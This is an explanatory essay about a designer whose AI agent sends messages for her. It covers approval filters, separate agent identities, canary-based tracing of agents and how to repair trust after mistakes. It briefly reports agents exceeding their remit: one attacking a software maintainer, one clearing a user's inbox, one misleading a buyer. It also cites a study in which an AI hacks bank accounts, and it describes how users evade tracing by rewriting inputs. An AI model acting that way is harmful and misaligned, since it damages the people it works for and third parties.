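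Suppose the agent writes 40 messages a day and the designer takes 20 seconds to approve each one, which adds up to a little over 13 minutes. Writing them herself at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, so the agent still saves her more than an hour. The time is therefore a weak objection to approving every message. A stronger one is that she will read the fortieth message badly.

She would do better to read fewer messages more carefully. Software could pick them out with three tests, and the agent would ask for her approval if a message met any of them. The first is whether the message goes to a person whose goodwill would be hard to replace. The second is whether it is a first message to someone or a kind of message the agent hasn't sent that person before. The third is whether it promises work, money, a date or a meeting.

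| Message | Important recipient | New | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster sizes, to a buyer who asked | No | No | No |
| First reply to a stranger who wants a logo | No | Yes | No |
| Third reminder to the architect | Yes | No | No |
| Condolences to the printer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three more rounds of free changes for a client | Yes | No | Yes |
| Address and pickup time for a marketplace buyer | No | No | Yes |

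If 12 of the 40 messages meet at least one test, she can spend a minute on each and still finish slightly sooner than if she had skimmed all 40. With the last row in place, Matt Robb would have known that a buyer was coming for his keyboard.

The other 28 go out unread. If one in a hundred contains a mistake, about seven will be wrong over five working weeks. Reading them all at 20 seconds each would take her nearly four hours in that time, and if she noticed mistakes only as often as Anthropic's testers did, she would catch one of the seven. That much reading is probably not worth it to avoid sending a poster buyer the wrong measurements, which she could correct when he writes back.

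Software can easily check the recipient against a list and search the mailbox to see whether a message is the first of its kind. Commitments are harder to detect because people word them vaguely. A filter for prices and dates would catch "£200 off" but miss "don't worry about the extra changes", so a language model would have to do this check, with uncertain cases sent to the designer for approval. She should also occasionally read a few of the other 28, chosen at random, because otherwise she would hear about a recurring mistake only from buyers who complain.

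## Giving the agent an identity of its own

Some bad messages will go out however carefully the designer chooses which ones to read. They would probably do her less harm if recipients could see that they came from her agent. The agent could write from its own address, sign as her assistant, and use her marketplace account through *delegated access*, in which a service recognizes the agent as an agent and gives it its own permissions, which can be revoked.

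Gmail's permission scopes already give an agent part of a separate identity, because a user can withdraw the agent's access without changing her password. But the agent's emails still go out under her address, so they look to the recipient like emails from her.

### Blocking the agent and keeping the person

A client who gets nine reminders from the designer's own address can stop them only by blocking her. If they came from a separate address, he could block that address and still get the emails she writes herself. Likewise, if the agent had its own identity on the marketplace, the marketplace could cut it off after forty near-identical replies and leave her account open.

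Separate identities would also improve records of who did what. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that access tokens, the digital passes that software shows to a service, name both the user and the agent. If the marketplace logged such tokens, the designer could show that the agent had sent a message, which she can seldom prove easily now. She would still have to show what she had told it to do.

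### How a signed delegation works

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a scheme that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that websites already use for sign-ins and permissions. For the designer, it would work like this:

1. She signs in to an identity provider, which issues an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, or its maker does so automatically. The agent gets its own ID token, which can list its abilities and limitations.
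3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how a service can check whether she has revoked it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the marketplace.
5. The marketplace verifies the tokens, checks that they belong together, and allows only what she has authorised.
6. It can record the agent's actions at a logging address given in the delegation token.

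The counterparty therefore learns the agent's limits, which it wouldn't if the user had only stated them in a private chat with the agent. If the token caps print orders at $500, the printer's website can refuse an order for $2,000. A printer who had seen the cap would also have a hard time claiming that the agent had apparent authority to exceed it.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as accounts and files, from limits on tasks. They would build on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them reliably. A language model could translate the user's plain-English wishes into formal rules for her to check. This would work for "answer buyers but don't change prices" but not for "don't irritate the architect", so an agent with a valid token would still send him a third reminder.

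The scheme is harder to apply when agents delegate tasks to other agents. If the designer's agent delegates delivery arrangements to a second agent, which delegates them to a third, the courier may want to know who authorised the booking. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to the person.

### Web Bot Auth

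A simpler system, Web Bot Auth, has got further in practice. The company that provides an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key to check the signature, which nobody could have made without the private key. The draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), explains that the website can then log, slow down, allow or block that address.

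The signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. The draft doesn't cover delegation or the identification of human users. If all of a provider's customers share one address, a website that blocks that address blocks all of them. To sanction only the designer's agent, the marketplace would have to combine the signature with her signed-in account. The marketplace can see both, so this seems feasible, but it would need its own rules for combining them.

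A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft in September 2026. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* describes it as optional for now, with few systems able to verify signatures. But several large companies already support it:

| Company | What it does with Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | Its firewall has let verified agents through automatically since November 2025 |
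| Akamai, which delivers and protects websites | Lets each website allow, challenge, delay or block verified agents |
| Shopify | Announced in May 2026 that signed agents could qualify for higher rate limits |
| Google | Began signing requests from its own crawlers in June 2026 |

The first row comes from an announcement by AWS (2025), the second from Akamai, and the last two from CHEQ, a security vendor with an interest in the subject. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* listed the now-withdrawn ChatGPT agent among the first four agents in its "signed" category. Signatures help a shop recognise an agent's provider, but they don't show whether the designer authorised the order.

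### Borrowed goodwill

The printer answers the designer's emails because he likes her. He might ignore the same request from an address he had never seen, and people tend to trust a message less when they know an AI wrote it. How much of her goodwill the agent can use depends on how closely its address is tied to her:

| Agent's address | Goodwill it borrows | What a recipient can block | Who suffers for a fault |
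|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | All of it | Only the designer herself | The designer |
| A separate one at her studio's domain | Some, if the recipient knows the studio | The agent alone | Partly the designer, and spam complaints count against her domain |
| One with no visible link to her | None | The agent alone | Mostly the agent's own name, unless somebody traces it |

An address with no link looks safest for her, but recipients have good reason to distrust it. *Tempting the Agent* explains why in a model of an AI agent that sells services. The agent has a reputation score and a measure of how much evidence supports it, and clients entrust more business to an agent that does well on both. In each round, its operator chooses between two options:

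- *Honest work.* The operator collects a fee and decides how much effort to put into quality, which affects later ratings.
- *Cheating once.* The operator takes a share of the value that clients have entrusted to the agent, then continues with a damaged reputation or pays to start again under a new name.

The main result is that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting. It brings in more future business, which the operator would lose by cheating, but it also means that clients have entrusted the agent with more to steal. When reputation changes very slowly and the operator has put down no deposit, temptation grows with reputation if

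*share the operator can steal > fee ÷ (1 − discount factor)*

The discount factor is how much the operator values income in the next round compared with the same income now. In the paper's baseline example, he can steal 70 cents of every dollar entrusted to the agent or earn an honest fee of 6 cents a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of 6-cent fees is worth 60 cents today, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. With a factor of 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20 and a better reputation strengthens honesty. (The formula gives only the direction of the effect. Whether cheating pays also depends on the cost of starting again and how much the new name can earn.)

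In the numerical results, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the cheat had to start again under a new name with almost no reputation than when he kept the old name with a damaged score. A deposit that the cheat would forfeit also generally reduced cheating, but it made honest operators put less effort into quality. These results come from theory and simulation, with no data from real markets.

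Although the designer isn't planning to cheat anybody, and fear of losing a name can't prevent an honest mistake, the model matters to her because the printer can't tell her unlinked agent from a spammer's. A spammer can drop a blocked address and open another, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can do the same under Web Bot Auth. She could reassure the printer by linking the agent to her own name, which she can't easily replace, but he would then associate its faults with her too.

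### Tracing an agent to an account

She could also keep her name off the agent's messages but let somebody find her if it does serious harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, developed a method for agents that use a language model on a vendor's computers:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive signal, called a *canary*, into something the agent will read. It might be an invented reference code in a reply.
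3. It notes when the agent read the canary and asks model vendors to search their logs for a short period around that time.
4. The vendor whose model received the canary finds the matching session and account. It can then warn the user or suspend her.

When users weren't trying to hide, the researchers recovered every reference code they had planted in test conversations. But a user who wants to avoid detection can remove the codes by having software rewrite whatever the agent reads. For such users, the researchers planted broader traits, such as a caller's mood or way of speaking, and looked for several of them together.

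In one test, each marked conversation contained five planted traits, and finding three counted as a match. This method detected 96.4 per cent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of the others. When software that knew every possible trait rewrote the messages, detection fell to 19.2 per cent. In another test, with nine traits, similar rewriting lowered detection only from 100 to 84.7 per cent. That rewriting also removed over a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which an agent would often need to do its job.

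A false-match rate of 1.5 per cent is too high to act on matches automatically. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were under way at the time, about 150 would match. The researchers therefore treat matches as candidates for people to investigate. Their search also excludes agents whose models run on the operator's own computer, so a determined harasser could avoid it by running a model locally.

The method might have helped Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an untraceable agent attacked. The site hosting the project could have planted a code in a reply, and if the agent used a vendor's model, the vendor could have looked for the account behind the agent. Few people would go to this trouble over a curt email, so tracing wouldn't give the printer much reason to trust an unlinked address for everyday business.

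### The loss of privacy

Tracing requires vendors to keep records of what each customer's agent has read. The designer's records would include her clients' emails, and the clients never agreed to this. Vendors would search these records themselves, and Chocron and colleagues want them to accept requests only from authorised bodies, log each request and review any match before acting. They also assume that the vendor hides each request from the user, so the designer might not know that an investigator was considering her as one of 150 candidates.

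They require a "legitimate basis" for each request, but much depends on what counts as one. Tracing an agent that threatens people seems justified. A retailer might also want to trace customers who use a shopping agent it forbids, which would be a heavy intrusion for something as minor as buying a box of ink.

Delegation tokens create a different privacy problem, because a central identity provider could learn which services the agent visits. South and colleagues suggest using verifiable credentials instead, which are signed digital statements that let a user reveal only the part a service needs. A shop might then learn that a verified person stands behind the agent without learning her name. This would protect her privacy better, but it wouldn't make the printer more likely to answer.

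### A rude secretary

Some of these problems existed long before AI agents. If a secretary is rude to a client, the client blames the secretary but also thinks less of the employer for hiring him and perhaps tolerating his manners for years. But the client knows the secretary has his own opinions, so the rudeness needn't mean that the employer dislikes the client. The employer can apologise and discipline the secretary, and the client will probably give her some credit for it.

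An agent with its own name gives the designer part of this protection. When she says her assistant wrote an email, that is easier to believe if the email came from the assistant's address than if it came from her own, which would make the explanation sound like an excuse.

But a secretary has a job and a reputation to lose, so the client can expect him to take some care. The client may also feel flattered that the designer pays somebody to answer his calls. He is less likely to feel flattered by a program that she uses to save time. If the program insults him, he may blame her mainly for choosing to let it write to him, and giving the program a separate address doesn't change that.

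Platforms may not separate the two either. Amazon and X hold users responsible for what software does through their accounts, so they could still sanction the designer when suspending the agent would be enough. Some sites also refuse agents that identify themselves, which gives users a reason to prefer agents that don't.

A separate identity therefore suits some messages much better than others. The studio's assistant can tell a poster buyer when his order will arrive, but the designer should ask the printer herself when she needs a rush job on a Friday.

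## What can be repaired afterwards

The designer's agent will sooner or later send something it shouldn't have, whichever name it signs. She then faces three questions that people often treat as one: can she undo the act, stop its consequences, and regain her previous standing?

### Undoing, stopping and regaining

Gmail's "Undo send" works by delaying each email for up to 30 seconds. If the designer catches a rude email in that time, the client never sees it. An hour later she can't undo it, but she can ring the client before he forwards it to his business partner.

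A person can correct a false public post that an agent made in their name at any time. The correction helps everyone who reads the post from then on, but not people who read the first version and never came back.

A platform can undo a ban completely, as Anthropic did for the Argentine company Belo after 15 hours. But buyers who wrote to a seller while she was suspended have probably bought elsewhere. She also can't tell whether the platform lowered her hidden risk score when it lifted the ban. If it didn't, a few busy days could get her banned again.

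| | Can she undo the act? | Can she stop the consequences? | Can she regain her standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email recalled within 30 seconds | Yes | Yes | She never lost any |
| Email the client has read | No | Sometimes, if she acts fast | Only if he forgives her |
| Corrected post | Yes | For later readers | With those who see the correction |
| Restored account | The platform can | From that day on | Permissions yes, hidden score perhaps |

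A person's standing can also recover after an act that nobody can undo. Usman lost an evening waiting outside Matt Robb's building, but he later bought something else from Robb.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

In his research on nuclear power, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that bad news lowered people's trust much more than good news raised it. He called this the asymmetry principle in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). If it also holds for clients, one insulting email from a person's AI agent could outweigh many pleasant ones.

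Later researchers found that the effect of news on trust depends on what people thought beforehand. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which both the type of news and people's initial trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but people with firm views mostly interpreted events to fit those views, and many Britons already opposed such food. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect.

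These studies were about industries, whereas a client knows the designer personally. The pattern still seems plausible for her, and if it holds, a bad email would do the most harm with clients who have just hired her.

### Apology and denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested what a person should say after a failure. They showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant whose former employer had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Depending on the version, the accusation was either that she hadn't known the tax rules (a failure of competence) or that she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then either took responsibility and apologised, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

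The students rated how likely they were to hire her on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two rows below come from a separate pilot with 71 students, so comparisons with the other two rows are rough.

| Average willingness to hire | Accused of ignorance | Accused of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation | 5.28 | 4.84 |
| Just after it | 3.26 | 2.00 |
| After an apology | 4.56 | 3.57 |
| After a denial | 4.22 | 4.45 |

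An apology restored more trust than a denial after the supposed mistake, and a denial restored more after the supposed fraud, but neither restored it fully. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how people judge evidence. Skilled people sometimes fail, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology at least promises improvement. But most people believe that only a dishonest person commits fraud, so admitting to it even once convinces them that the person is dishonest.

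In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. When she was accused of ignorance and found guilty, willingness to hire her was 2.85 if she had denied it and 4.21 if she had apologized. The gap was nearly as large when she was accused of acting intentionally. But students who learned that she had committed deliberate fraud rated her integrity about equally low whether or not she had lied about it. The researchers worried that this gives guilty people too little reason to be honest.

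The participants were students judging a stranger on film, and the researchers left the study of long relationships to later work. The designer also can't usefully deny that an email came from her account. She can truthfully deny only that she wrote it or meant it.

### What "my AI sent it" admits

"I'm sorry, my AI sent it" is an apology that blames an outside cause. In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) compared such apologies with ones that accept the blame, using the same kind of interview with 189 students. Accepting the blame repaired trust better after a failure of competence, while blaming an outside cause repaired it better after a failure of integrity. The researchers add that people are least likely to believe an outside cause after a failure of integrity, where it would help most.

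When someone tells a client that their AI agent made a mistake, what they are admitting depends on what the client thinks happened. Suppose a poster buyer believes the designer lied about when she dispatched his order. If she tells him that her agent got the date wrong and she hadn't checked it, she denies lying but admits to poor supervision, which is a failure of competence. She should then accept the blame for the poor supervision and say what she has changed.

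If she used the same sentence about the condolence note, she would be admitting to the printer that she hadn't thought of him, which is what hurts him. If she had already accepted his thanks for the note, she would also be admitting that she had deceived him.

The broken promise of free changes lies somewhere between these cases. The client may believe that the agent made the offer and still think an honest business would keep it. Doing one of the three rounds free would probably do more than an explanation to persuade him that the business is honest.

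People seem willing to blame a machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts. Participants blamed the system more than the user. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one party reduced the blame people gave the other, whether the party was human or machine. On that evidence, telling a client about the agent could take some blame off the designer.

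A person who explains that her AI agent sent a damaging email may still be blamed if her settings let it send without asking. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that people hold a person more responsible for an AI's mistake if she could in theory have taken control, even if she had no time to do so. Nearly every email agent has a setting that makes it ask first, and a client who knows this may reasonably wonder why she had turned it off.

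People's views on who is to blame can also differ from their views on who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. A client who blames the software may still expect a refund from the designer because he hired her.

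The closest business research gives mixed advice on apologies, and none of its experiments tested an apology for an email sent by an agent. In an experiment with 368 people, *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* found that an organisation's apology was more credible than an excuse or a refusal. This credibility helped to repair trust, but the apology also had a drawback that worked against repair. Saying nothing is probably worse, because it neither answers the suspicion of guilt nor promises improvement, as *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) concluded from two laboratory studies of reticence.

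The designer should write the apology herself, because an apology is supposed to show her moral character. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people learn less about a sender's moral character from messages labelled as AI-assisted. The same finding suggests that labelling a rude message this way might make the reader less sure what kind of person she is.

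### Rights against a platform in Europe

A client can refuse to discuss his reasons for leaving. In the European Union, a platform that closes an account often can't. Suppose the designer lived in Dublin and her marketplace suspended her after the agent sent forty near-identical replies. She could rely on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, and on Regulation 2019/1150, which protects businesses that sell through them:

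| Rule | What the platform owes her | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Specific reasons, including the facts, the rule she broke, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision | Deceptive, high-volume commercial content |
| DSA, Article 20 | A free internal complaint system, open to her for at least six months, in which software alone may not decide | Small platforms |
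| DSA, Article 21 | Cooperation with a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days and charges her little or nothing | Small platforms; the decision isn't binding |
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 4 | Reasons for a suspension by the time it starts, and 30 days' notice before closing her account | Among others, repeated breaches of the terms |

The exceptions can apply to the mistakes an agent makes. A platform that mistakes forty honest replies for deceptive spam will also think it does not have to give her reasons. An agent tends to repeat an error until somebody stops it, so the marketplace may be able to show repeated breaches by the time it acts, and close the account without notice.

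It is also unclear how far the DSA covers bans imposed simply for using an agent. Articles 17 and 20 apply when a platform objects to information the user provided, such as a listing or a message. If a retailer closes a customer's account because her agent bought ink, it is objecting to how she used the site. Regulation 2019/1150 wouldn't help her either, because it protects sellers, not shoppers, and the European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025.

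### The United States

No general federal law in the United States entitles a banned user to notice, reasons or an appeal. Most terms of service let the platform close an account more or less as it likes, and courts have often dismissed lawsuits over bans under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms' decisions about users' content. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest social networks to explain removals and hear appeals. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the challenge to that law back to the lower courts without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

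An American designer therefore mostly depends on whatever appeal the platform offers. Platforms worry about helping fraudsters, which is a fair reason to withhold the exact threshold, but a weak reason to refuse to tell someone who has sold there for five years which rule she broke.

### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's moderation decisions, published its first decision on a permanently disabled account on 4 June 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. No AI agent was involved, and the man's behaviour was nothing like the designer's.

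The Board's wider findings matter more to her. Meta disables an account immediately for an egregious violation, or after enough strikes, which expire after a year. The Board found Meta's explanations of these systems hard to follow and partly contradictory. One page said a user might be barred from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, and another said after ten. Instagram had no temporary suspension for breaking its rules. Short of a permanent ban, it could only stop a user from broadcasting live, which many people never do.

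More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said they didn't know why they had lost their accounts, or couldn't appeal. Some said that strangers had taken over the account and broken the rules, which is the closest any of them came to the designer's problem. Others reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. (People with a grievance are the likeliest to comment, so this is poor evidence of how often it happens.)

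The Board wants platforms to tell users which rule they broke, disclose the role of automation, and let them see the reasons even after they have lost the account. It also wants platforms to let users argue their case in writing and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It reasoned that an appeal isn't effective if the same automated process reviews the same facts again. Explaining in writing would be especially useful to the designer, because the platform's records show what her account did but not that an agent did it.

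The principles in the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* are for the industry and are not formal recommendations to Meta, because the case was a pilot. Meta referred the case itself. Under its current rules, the Board can't hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts. The Board says it applied international human rights law and that First Amendment analysis would offer similar principles. But the First Amendment restrains governments, so a banned user can't enforce it against Instagram.

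### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic's published figures show that it overturned about 11 bans for every 100 appeals it received in the first half of 2026. An honest user's chances are probably better, because spammers can appeal too, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

The Board's list of statistics that platforms should publish includes the number of disabled accounts, broken down by rule and region. It omits the share of appeals that succeed, which a banned seller would most want to know.

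### What the designer needs for a repair

Her agent should keep a log of every message it sent, with the recipient, the time and the instruction it was following. She needs this to apologise accurately, since an explanation that later proves false can do more harm than the original mistake. She should store a copy outside the accounts the agent uses, because some people who wrote to the Board said they couldn't download their content after a ban.

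She also needs to hear about a problem quickly. If Muse had alerted Robb as soon as it told Usman that he was at home, Robb would have had eleven minutes to explain before Usman left.

Finally, she needs a list of everyone affected, which may include people the agent never wrote to. If it sent one client another client's quote, the log lists only the recipient, and she has to work out whose quote it was. She doesn't have to apologise to everyone on the list. Thirty buyers who were given a wrong delivery date all need the right one, but a client who never noticed that an email was slightly brisk may start to mind if she points it out. When she can't tell whether he noticed, a friendly message about their current work is probably safer than an apology.

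### What stays lost

Even a quick and complete repair does not undo the losses that came before it. If the designer sells $15,000 worth of posters a year at a steady rate, an account that stays closed for the 90 days of a European dispute loses her about $3,700 in sales, and more if the closure includes Christmas. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaking the Act, but a platform can follow every step of the procedure and still suspend her wrongly.

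Unanswered messages are harder to put right. When Summer Yue's agent cleared out her inbox, she could in principle have recovered the emails from the trash. But if the designer's agent archives a new client's enquiry and she finds it three weeks later, the client has already hired somebody else. An apology would do little, because he had no earlier opinion of her to restore and already knows she didn't reply.

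She can't repair a loss she doesn't know about. The architect who took his autumn brochure elsewhere never complained, so she doesn't know to apologise. If she rang him anyway, she might learn about the third reminder and win the next brochure, but another designer's version of the autumn one is already at the printer's.
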